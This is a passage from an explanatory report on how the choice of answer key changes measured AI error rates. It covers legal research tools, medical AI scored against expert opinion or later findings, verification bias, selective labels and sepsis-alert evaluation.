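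The researchers describe 20 hallucinations by the three legal tools in detail, and none involves an invented case. One Westlaw answer cites a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The other 19 misstate the law or misuse real sources, for instance by attributing to a court an argument that it had rejected. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations rather than at random, but if they are at all typical, an error rate that counted only invented authorities would be close to zero for all three tools.

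The effect of the last two steps of the check can also be estimated from the contributing causes that Magesh and colleagues recorded for each hallucination. One category, "inapplicable authority", covers sources that courts had overruled and sources for the wrong court, statute or jurisdiction. It contributed to 38% of hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, 34% by Ask Practical Law AI and 23% by Westlaw. If an evaluator ignored all of these hallucinations, the rates would fall from 17% to 10% for Lexis+ AI, from 17% to 11% for Ask Practical Law AI and from 33% to 25% for Westlaw. The true effect would be smaller, because many of these answers had other faults as well.

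A guarantee that every link leads to a real case still saves readers from searching for cases that do not exist, but they may mistake it for a guarantee that the answer is right. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a lawyer who quoted LexisNexis's claim in court and wrote of relying on its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The lawyer later had to pay a $3,500 fine and inform the bar.

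LexisNexis became more careful in its claims. When it released a second version of Lexis+ AI in 2024, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection", though it still promised hallucination-free linked citations. According to LLRX, when the company introduced its assistant Protégé in January 2025, it spoke only of reducing hallucinations.

### Which Thomson Reuters product was tested

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused all three requests for access from Magesh and colleagues. They tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Stanford's early announcement, which infoDOCKET quotes, called Thomson Reuters "the parent company of Westlaw" and gave an error rate of more than 17%. A reader could easily have taken this as a result for Westlaw's research tool.

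Magesh and colleagues defend calling Ask Practical Law AI a Westlaw product. Thomson Reuters offered it on the Westlaw platform, and law schools including Yale and Berkeley described it as a Westlaw product. The company also marketed the underlying articles for general legal research. These are good reasons for testing the product, but it was a poor guide to what Thomson Reuters could do with a full database of cases and statutes.

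After the first results came out, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and they added it to the test. A later announcement from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, names both this tool and Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. Whether the second test made Thomson Reuters look better or worse depends on whether a reader gives more weight to accuracy or to hallucination.

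These results are no guide to the tools lawyers can buy today, because both companies have since replaced the products tested. The researchers noticed the answers changing even during the study, particularly those of Lexis+ AI. The figures still show how much the definition of an error matters.

### Checking only that a case exists

Newer studies have used both narrower and broader checks. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

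The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the case name did not match the reference. One citation, for example, paired the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the reference 995 F.2d 348, which belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They did not check whether a case supported the argument, so they describe their figures as a lower bound.

The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The rise may be partly because newer models cite less famous cases. The cases that GPT-3.5 cited typically had more than 500 citations from other cases, compared with 105 for those cited by one GPT-4o model. GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model either, so the increase does not show how today's models would do.

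The 6.57% rate can't be compared directly with the 17% to 33% in Magesh and colleagues' study, because it is a share of citations and theirs is a share of answers. If mistakes are independent, a document with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one bad citation at a rate of 6.57%, and about a 12% chance at 1.23%. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the share of documents with a bad citation can rise even if the rate per citation stays the same.

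Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find bad citations. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had tools like ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. The errors were invented cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations or false accounts of what a court had decided. They added 300 case descriptions written by language models, which they checked by hand because the original labels only recorded whether two AI outputs agreed.

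GPT-5 found 82.8% of the errors using search tools. Its F1 score of 60.5% implies that roughly half of the citations it flagged were correct according to the key. It found only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the page information needed to check them.

The key treats every citation that the researchers left unchanged as correct, but lawyers made mistakes before AI too. In a separate test on older briefs from state supreme courts, the system found several real citation errors. If the federal briefs contain similar errors, some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms are mistakes in the key.

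Whether the altered quotations count as errors depends on the purpose of the check. Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words with synonyms, without changing the meaning. A judge would object to a quotation that does not appear in the cited case, but an evaluator checking only whether the case supports the argument would find nothing wrong.

### Scoring whether a source supports the argument

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a broader check to long legal research reports in Chinese. Each of its 72 tasks gives a system a main question and a list of subtopics. Every citation in the resulting report gets separate scores for existence, fidelity (whether the report describes the source accurately) and applicability (whether the source supports the specific claim). The benchmark multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the citation's overall score zero.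 The report's Trust score is the average of these products.

Two further scores, Coverage and Support, use a different answer key. Li and colleagues built the tasks from existing legal research documents and turned the documents' contents into 585 marking criteria and 1,459 pieces of evidence. Coverage measures how fully a report discusses the required points, and Support measures how much legal authority it supplies for them. All scores run from 0 to 1.

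| System | Existence | Trust | Coverage | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui (legal product) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Deli DR (research agent) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Deli LegalAI (legal product) | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Qwen36 Plus | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Qwen DR (research agent) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

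The bottom five systems fall two to three times as far short of a perfect score on Trust as on existence alone. Deli LegalAI, for example, falls about 7 points short on existence and 20 on Trust. An evaluation that only checked whether the sources were real would have missed about 13 of those 20 points.

Farui and GPT-5 seem to be exceptions, but probably only because a report with no statute or case citations automatically gets a Trust score of 1. Multiplying the average existence, fidelity and applicability scores gives about 0.82 for Farui and 0.74 for GPT-5, well below their Trust scores. For the other five systems, the product is within 0.03 of the Trust score. Farui and GPT-5 therefore probably wrote a fair number of reports without citations. Farui ranks first on Trust but covers less than half of the required material, much as Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate but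 gave few accurate answers.

Access to a legal database did not reliably fix these problems. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen36 Plus a search tool for statutes, its Trust score rose from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a search tool for cases increased the number of case citations from 4 to 146 and raised Support to 0.49, but Trust fell to 0.74 because the system found more authorities without using them better. Feedback on existence, fidelity and applicability improved the reports more clearly than removing citations to nonexistent sources.

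### Questions without a settled answer

Even an evaluator who has read every relevant case may be unable to write a reliable answer key, because the sources sometimes conflict. US federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states called a circuit, can interpret the same statute differently until the Supreme Court settles the matter. Magesh and colleagues included 19 questions about such disagreements and named a circuit in each, without which two opposite answers could both be correct. One question asked whether prosecutors in the Sixth Circuit must prove that a defendant accused of harbouring undocumented immigrants acted intentionally.

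The answer key for legal questions also needs a date, as it does for opioid conversions. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. The researchers marked this as a hallucination because the Fifth Circuit had ruled in 2023 that the federal ban was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, shortly after the test, so an answer that was wrong when the tool gave it would now be right.

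An answer key can also be out of date when it is written. One question concerned the time limit for certain whistleblower claims, on which the Supreme Court had ruled in 2005. Congress later changed the statute, and Lexis+ AI explained the change and cited the new version. The researchers gave it credit because they looked beyond the original case. Automatic grading against the 2005 decision could have marked the better answer wrong.

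If no court has decided a question, lawyers have to argue from the wording of the statute and from similar cases, and competent lawyers may reach different conclusions even when the court and date are specified. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no set of documents that definitively answers a new question. Any single answer in the answer key is then a prediction or an expert opinion, even if it comes with a list of authorities.

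An answer key based on the majority view among lawyers marks competent minority opinions as wrong, just as a key based on a majority vote of doctors does. If 20 of 100 questions are unsettled, an AI system that gives the minority view on all 20 will have a measured error rate of at least 20%, even if it explains both sides well.

The evaluator could instead make "unsettled" the correct answer and require the system to describe the competing arguments. But whoever writes the answer key must then make a legal judgment about whether the law is unsettled. Lexis+ AI once answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled on the test for causation in a type of employment claim. The researchers marked this as a hallucination because a recent decision controlled the issue and the conflicting cases were older lower-court rulings. Rewarding every answer that called the law unclear would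 encourage systems to express doubt about settled law.

If the law is unsettled, an evaluator can wait for a court to rule and use the ruling as the answer key, but nobody could have looked up that ruling when the client asked. The evaluator can also exclude unsettled questions and report how many there were. The error rate then applies only to settled law, although clients often pay lawyers for advice on unsettled questions.

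## Medical AI scored against expert opinion and against later findings

A dermatologist who removes a suspicious mole usually gets the pathologist's answer within weeks, while a lawyer may wait years for a court to settle a question. In medicine, evaluators can therefore sometimes score the same AI answers twice, first against expert opinion and then against a biopsy result or the patient's recovery. Because the AI's answers don't change, any difference in the measured error rate comes from the choice of ground truth.

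### The same skin images with two keys

In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) used 804 close-up images of skin lesions, 402 of them melanomas and 402 harmless moles according to biopsy. Dermatologists from nine German university hospitals had classified the same images by eye, with about 21 judging each one. Their majority vote matched the biopsy on 527 images (66%). The vote labeled 141 melanomas as moles and 136 moles as melanomas.

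The researchers trained an image-recognition network on the votes and, separately, on the biopsy results. They then scored both versions against both keys, using 384 of the images for testing:

| | Accuracy against the vote | Accuracy against the biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the vote | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Trained on the biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

Scoring the vote-trained network against the biopsy instead of the vote raises its measured error rate from 25.0% to 35.8%, although its answers are the same. The ranking also reverses, because each version outperforms the other by about 10 points when the scoring labels come from the same source as its training labels.

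By the formula for shared mistakes, the gap comes mainly from images that the dermatologists' vote got wrong. Judged against biopsy, the vote was wrong on 35% of the test images. Where the vote was right, both versions of the network were wrong on about 20% of images. Where the vote was wrong, the biopsy-trained version was wrong on 37% of images and the vote-trained version on 65%. Training on the vote therefore did almost no harm on images the dermatologists had judged correctly, but it led the network to repeat many of their mistakes.

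A network trained on expert labels can learn the experts' mistakes, because nothing in the training data distinguishes a wrong label from a right one. Random errors partly cancel out, but if dermatologists tend to call small, evenly coloured melanomas harmless, a network trained on their votes will learn to do the same.

Even the biopsy-trained version did worse where the dermatologists were wrong, probably because some images are hard for everyone. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of network on a public collection of skin images and found 823 images that all five got wrong. Randomly spread mistakes would have produced about three such images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had got right. They were correct on 66.2% of the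 easy images and 29.6% of the difficult ones.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain this, because biopsies had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels that Cino and colleagues could trace for the difficult images. Poor image quality explains some of it, since the dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. An answer key based on expert opinion is therefore likely to be least reliable on the images that AI gets wrong. This wouldn't always hide the AI's mistakes, though, because with eight possible diagnoses the experts and the AI could choose different wrong ones.

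The gap of about 10 points in Hekler and colleagues' study is probably larger than it would be in ordinary practice. Every lesion in the study had been suspicious enough for a doctor to order a biopsy, and the dermatologists saw only an image. Most moles seen in a clinic are obviously harmless, so a majority vote there would be right far more often and the choice of ground truth would matter less. But doctors don't biopsy obviously harmless moles, so the majority vote on those can't be checked against a biopsy result.

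### Language models scored both ways

Studies of language models rarely allow such a clear comparison, even when they use two answer keys. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (De Luca, Menna and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 90 growths on the surface of the eye. Pathologists classified 40 as cancerous or precancerous and 50 as benign. Three eye specialists also agreed on a diagnosis for each growth, without knowing the pathology results.

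Given images and a written description of each case, the model correctly classified growths as dangerous or benign in 71 of 90 cases (78.9%) when scored against pathology. The paper reports the model's agreement with the specialists only as a kappa of 0.58. Because the model called exactly half of the growths dangerous, chance agreement is 50% however the specialists classified them. If the kappa refers to the same two-way choice, the model therefore also agreed with the specialists in 71 of 90 cases, and its measured error rate is 21% against either standard.

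The specialists could still have disagreed with the pathologists a good deal. If they were wrong about 20 growths and the model repeated 10 of those mistakes, the two error rates would also be equal. The published kappa of 0.58 may also be for the model's agreement with pathology, not with the specialists. The model's kappa against pathology works out at the same value, and the paper's methods section describes kappa as a measure of agreement with the reference standard, which was pathology. This is hard to check because De Luca and colleagues did not save the model's full responses.

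Other recent studies use a different answer key for each question. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026) uses pathology to check whether models can tell malignant from benign disease. For the breast cases, it uses the final impressions to check the models' scores on a standard scale for breast scans. A difference between the two results could come from either the question or the answer key.

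The same problem arises in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), which covers 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best of seven models chose the same urgency level as emergency physicians for 61.7% of patients. The study also tested whether the models could predict which patients the hospital would admit. Admission happens later, but it doesn't show whether the urgency level was right, because someone with a dislocated shoulder may need quick treatment and still go home the same day. Doctors also decide whom to admit, so this ground truth contains expert opinion too.

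Even two answer keys that come from experts can measure different things. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (2026) asked language models to find missed chances to make a diagnosis in 288 emergency visits. The models were about equally good at telling missed chances from other visits, but some answered "yes" on less evidence, so they agreed with physicians to different degrees. Suppose two models rank 100 visits in the same order of suspicion, but one flags the top 10 and the other the top 40. A physician who flags 10 will agree more often with the first model, although the second could match it with a higher threshold.

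### Comparisons across different studies

Reviews that combine many studies have larger samples but provide weaker evidence about how the choice of ground truth affects measured accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies* (Parkash, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2022) pooled results for AI systems that look for disease in the digestive tract. Sensitivity was 90.5% in studies that used expert opinion as the ground truth and 79.8% in those that used histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Because the two figures come from different groups of studies, the gap does not by itself show that histopathology reveals AI mistakes that experts overlook.

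But the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 38.2% to 96.2%, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a difference in the other direction. Specificity was higher with histopathology, at 97.6% compared with 93.3%.

The two groups of studies also involved different tasks. Of the 14 studies that used histopathology, 11 were in the review's group on neoplasms (cancers and growths that may become cancerous), compared with 4 of the 20 that used experts. Most of the others tested whether AI could detect polyps or other visible abnormalities. Noticing a polyp is usually easier than telling whether it is dangerous, and sensitivity across all keys was 94.0% for polyps and 86.3% for neoplasms. The difference in tasks could account for much of the gap between the keys.

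A review can also hide the effect of the answer key by grouping different keys together. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 92% in studies that used a consensus of experts and 90% in studies that used other keys. Some studies in the second group relied on a single expert or on routine X-ray reports, which are also expert opinion. Only two used CT scans, which can show fractures that are invisible on an ordinary X-ray, and their sensitivities were 42% and 72%, the lowest in the review.

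The study with a sensitivity of 42% looked at chest X-rays, on which rib fractures are hard to see, and tested a product that no other study in the review tested. The study with a sensitivity of 72% is more informative because it covered hands and wrists, for which the review's pooled sensitivity was 95%, and used BoneView, the product that appears most often in the review. Using CT as the answer key probably explains part of the drop from 95% to 72%, because a key made by experts who read only the X-ray leaves out fractures they can't see. But patients who get a CT scan may also have more confusing injuries than those who don't, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the key alone.

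*Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* (2026), a review of studies on diseases of the mouth and jaw, found that the studies differed substantially in both their patients and their reference standards. One study included only patients with oral lichen planus, so a model that gave this diagnosis every time would have scored 100%.

To isolate the effect of changing the ground truth, an evaluator has to keep the patients, the task and the AI's answers the same. A review can do this only if the original studies did.

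### How long to wait for a cancer

Choosing an outcome as the key doesn't settle everything, because someone still has to decide how long to wait for it. In breast screening, a mammogram usually counts as showing cancer if the woman receives a diagnosis within a set period. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tried four periods on Swedish screening records. The original radiologists' decisions stayed the same throughout:

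| Follow-up period | Radiologists' measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

The radiologists appear to have missed 7% of cancers when the follow-up period was shortest and 67% when it was longest. When radiologists spot a tumour, they call the woman back and she is soon diagnosed. If they miss it, it may not be found until it causes symptoms or until the next screening, which in Sweden is normally two years later. A 12-month key therefore includes nearly all the cancers that the radiologists found and few of those they missed.

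A short follow-up period puts AI at a disadvantage. Suppose an AI system flags a tumour that the radiologists overlooked, and the woman's next screening leads to a diagnosis after 25 months. The flag would count as a false alarm if the follow-up period was 12 or 24 months, but as correct if it was 36 months. Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems and found that radiologists did better than all of them with 12 or 24 months of follow-up, and about equally well with 36 months. They suspect that short follow-up also explains why an earlier review found 94% of AI systems less accurate than radiologists.

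One recommendation is to count cancers diagnosed within 36 months of the mammogram, as the shortest follow-up period that does not favour radiologists. This period includes the next round of screening, which can reveal tumours missed in the first. That is a stronger reason for choosing it than equal scores for radiologists and AI, since one might really be better than the other. A much longer period would count some cancers as missed when they could not have been detected. Some cancers diagnosed in the fourth year were probably too small to see on the original mammogram, or not there at all, so neither a radiologist nor an AI system made a mistake by missing them.

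### How much of the history the graders see

Experts' answer keys can also change when the experts receive more information. People with wet age-related macular degeneration have leaking blood vessels at the back of the eye and need repeated injections to protect their sight. At each visit, a specialist decides whether to inject or wait. A small pocket of fluid on a scan might call for an injection if it is new, but not if it has been stable for a year.

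Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, compared an AI system with specialists' routine decisions. The system used only the current scan, while the specialists could also see earlier scans, eyesight measurements and notes. The system agreed with the specialists in 83.2% of 429 examinations. Three senior specialists then reviewed the disagreements with the patient's full history, without knowing what the AI or the first specialist had recommended. Measured against the answers as revised by this review, the system's accuracy was 85.5%.

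Part of this increase may come from the choice of cases to review. The senior specialists regraded all 72 disagreements but only 25 of the 357 cases in which the AI and the first specialist had agreed. They changed the decision in one of those 25. If they had regraded the other 332 and changed the same share, the system's accuracy would have been about 82.5%, slightly lower than before the review. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single changed decision.

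Rothaus and colleagues also report an accuracy of 92.9% in an "information-matched" group of 393 examinations, and suggest that part of the disagreement was due to information the system lacked. To form this group, they first removed 17 examinations in which something other than the scan, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, had affected the decision. This and a small change in the system's threshold raised accuracy to 88.6%. They then removed another 19 because the image was poor or the graders had needed more information than the current scan provided.

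By the paper's counts, the system had been wrong on all of the last 19 examinations removed and on 14 of the 17 removed earlier. This is expected, because the reviewers looked for such problems mainly where the AI and the clinic disagreed. Removing so many mistakes and so few correct answers was bound to improve the score. Of the last 19 examinations, 12 had poor images and only 7 required earlier scans or clinical history. Removing just those 7 would have raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.1%.

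A fairer test would have the senior specialists grade every examination twice, once from the current scan alone and once with the full history. The first set of grades would show how well the system reads a scan, and the second would show how often its advice suits the patient. A clinic considering the system needs the second figure, even though the system was not given the history.

### Expert ratings and patient results in Kenya

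Once a tool is in use, researchers can also check whether patients do better. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which is built on GPT-4o. It checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship, and often see patients without a doctor.

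*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed notes from the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. This difference was not statistically significant.

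Physicians identified far more failures than patients reported. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. If that was a 16% reduction, the physicians must have found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits without AI. The same calculation for treatment errors gives more than half. Only about one patient in 23 reported not feeling better. Many coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician does, so a patient's recovery doesn't show whether an antibiotic was necessary.

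The physicians also judged written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to record more, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When GPT-4.1 evaluated the visits in place of the physicians, the reduction was 19% instead of 16% for diagnostic errors and 22% instead of 13% for treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes both models.

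A later randomised trial at Penda again used both kinds of measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate when the clinician had used AI. Both differences were statistically significant.

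Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, which gave an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of AI (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show that AI reduced treatment failure, but it couldn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. With only 196 failures among 9,347 patients, even a real improvement would be hard to detect.

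The advice may also have had less effect because clinicians often didn't follow it fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

The trial's 14-day outcome can also miss serious errors. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer who credited the AI tool with helping her catch an infant's heart murmur that she said she would normally have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had sent the child home, nothing might have gone wrong within 14 days, and the trial would have recorded a success, even though an expert who later learned of the defect would have counted a serious error. Experts also decided which events in the trial counted as treatment failures, so even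 this outcome depended partly on their judgment.

### More cancers found in Sweden

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, which included about 106,000 women, had a clearer result on detection but also left the benefit to patients uncertain. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists, as Schurz and colleagues describe. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the AI group did not have more false alarms.

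The trial also counted interval cancers, cancers that screening failed to catch in time and that came to light before the next one. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sensitivity can rise without much of a fall in interval cancers (those found between screenings). The trial's ground truth is the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers, so each extra tumour found at screening adds to both the successes and the total. Suppose the group without AI had 100 cancers, 74 found at screening and 26 interval cancers. With 12% fewer interval cancers, an AI group of the same size would have 23, and screening must have found about 95 for sensitivity to be 80.5%. Even if there had still been 26 interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%.

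In this example, screening with AI finds 21 more cancers, but only 3 fewer appear before the next screening. Many of the other 18 may be tumours the next screening would have found anyway, though finding them two years earlier could still help. Some might never have caused any harm. The measured sensitivity counts all 18 as successes.

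## Why outcomes can also be a faulty answer key

The Swedish trial could count a tumour only if screening or a symptom revealed it. Many outcomes have a similar weakness. Someone must order the biopsy, grant the loan or release the defendant before there is a result to compare with the AI system's output, and that decision often depends on the same evidence the system uses.

### When only some cases get the test

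Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 skin lesions, 100 of which are cancers. It flags 80 of the cancers and 90 of the 900 healthy lesions, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. Doctors biopsy every flagged lesion but only a random tenth of the rest:

| | Cancer | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsied | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged, biopsied | 2 | 81 | 83 |
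| Not flagged, not biopsied | 18 | 729 | 747 |

If an evaluator uses only the 253 lesions with a biopsy result, the system's sensitivity appears to be 98% (it flagged 80 of 82 cancers) and its specificity 47% (it left 81 of 171 healthy lesions unflagged). The overall error rate rises from 11% to 36%, although every biopsy result is correct. If doctors biopsied only the flagged lesions, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity 0% for almost any system, good or bad.

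Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* cites a review that found it in 15 of 42 studies of children's medicine from the late 1980s. A later review of cancer tests found that only 10 of 25 studies mentioned it as a possible problem.

The bias can be corrected in this example because the share of cancers among biopsied lesions is still accurate within each group. Among unflagged lesions with a biopsy, 2 of 83 are cancers, or 2.4%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the Begg and Greenes method, which applies that share to the unflagged lesions without a biopsy. This gives 20 missed cancers in total and the correct sensitivity of 80%.

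But the correction is based on only two cancers. A random tenth of the unflagged lesions would contain no cancers about 12% of the time, which would make the corrected sensitivity 100%. If it contained four, the corrected sensitivity would be 67%. Simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* confirm that the standard corrections are inadequate when a test has few known misses.

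Doctors also rarely choose lesions at random. If they picked the 83 most worrying of the unflagged lesions, they might find 10 of the 20 missed cancers. The correction would then treat the other 747 lesions as equally likely to be cancerous, giving an estimate of 100 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 44%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 89%.

Some studies use a different reference standard for patients who seem healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients whose scans were normal or nearly normal, 57 had their results checked by angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers judged the other 74 to be free of clots because no sign of one appeared during follow-up. A patient whose small clot dissolved by itself would therefore count as never having had one. Using the better test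 mainly for positive results tends to overstate both sensitivity and specificity, but giving it to everyone may be unethical if it is risky or unpleasant.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*, a name Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2017. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with pretrial release, citing a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues. The problem is harder to fix than a missing biopsy because the outcome never happened, so nobody can go back and check whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

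Suppose 200 loan applicants look identical on paper. A loan officer interviews them all, approves the 100 with convincing plans and rejects the others. Five of the approved borrowers default, and 30 of the rejected applicants would have defaulted if approved. An AI system that uses only the paperwork predicts a 5% risk for all 200, which matches the bank's records because they only cover approved borrowers. If the bank then replaced the officer with the system and approved everyone, 17.5% would default.

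The usual remedy is to assume rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same paperwork. In this example, that gives 5% again. *Robust Design and Evaluation* notes that existing computer science methods generally make this assumption, which fails when the decision-maker knew something relevant that isn't in the records.

The remedy also requires the bank to have approved at least a few applicants of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this assumption as rarely reasonable. In bail decisions, for example, if every judge detains defendants with a certain record, there are no released defendants with that record to compare them with.

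An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by reporting a range. If none of the 100 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all 200 is 2.5%, and if all of them would have, it is 52.5%. A range this wide is little use to a bank, and narrowing it requires assuming how much riskier the rejected applicants were. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for cases where a judge knows more than the algorithm. It gives single estimates only under the two assumptions described above.

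Lakkaraju and colleagues instead used differences between judges. In a court that assigns defendants to judges at random, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 and a strict judge 70. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90, has the algorithm "detain" the 20 it rates as riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 70 reoffended. If fewer did than among the strict judge's 70, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate. This comparison uses only outcomes that actually happened, but the judges' caseloads have to be comparable, and the method can't test the algorithm on the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

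Expert opinion can also fill in some missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) discusses a hotline for suspected child maltreatment, where the outcome is known only for reports that staff decide to follow up. The paper combines observed outcomes with expert decisions from cases where the experts are consistent. In its simulations, this method gave the best predictions in every setting except the one where it is known to fail. But any mistake that all the experts share would become part of the answer key.

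A bank can build a better answer key more directly by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, if it accepts the extra defaults. A court can hardly use this method, because it would have to release dangerous defendants at random.

### Warnings that prevent the event

An AI system can also look worse than it is because people acted on its advice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hospital patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. The system flags 80 of them, along with 90 others who were never at risk. Doctors treat everyone the system flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80. The records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of whom had been flagged.

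The system's measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the share of its warnings that appear correct falls from 47% to 24%. If treatment always worked, measured sensitivity would be 0%, because only the 20 patients the system missed would deteriorate. Retraining the system on these records would teach it that patients it had correctly identified as at risk were safe.

Hospitals can avoid this by first running a new system without showing anyone its warnings. But doctors will still act on their own suspicions, which can make the system look better than it is.

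*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. The study examined a model that many US hospitals use, made by the medical software company Epic. The model gives each patient a risk score every 20 minutes, and the University of Michigan's hospital set it to send an alert when the score reached 6 out of 100. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

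The list of sepsis cases stayed the same throughout, but Kamran and colleagues varied which of the model's scores counted:

| Scores counted | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

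AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. About 5% of alerts were correct by the strictest count. Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, an alert at that stage gave doctors practically no information.

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model uses antibiotics as one of its inputs, so much of its apparent skill seems to have come from the treatment decisions of doctors who were already worried.

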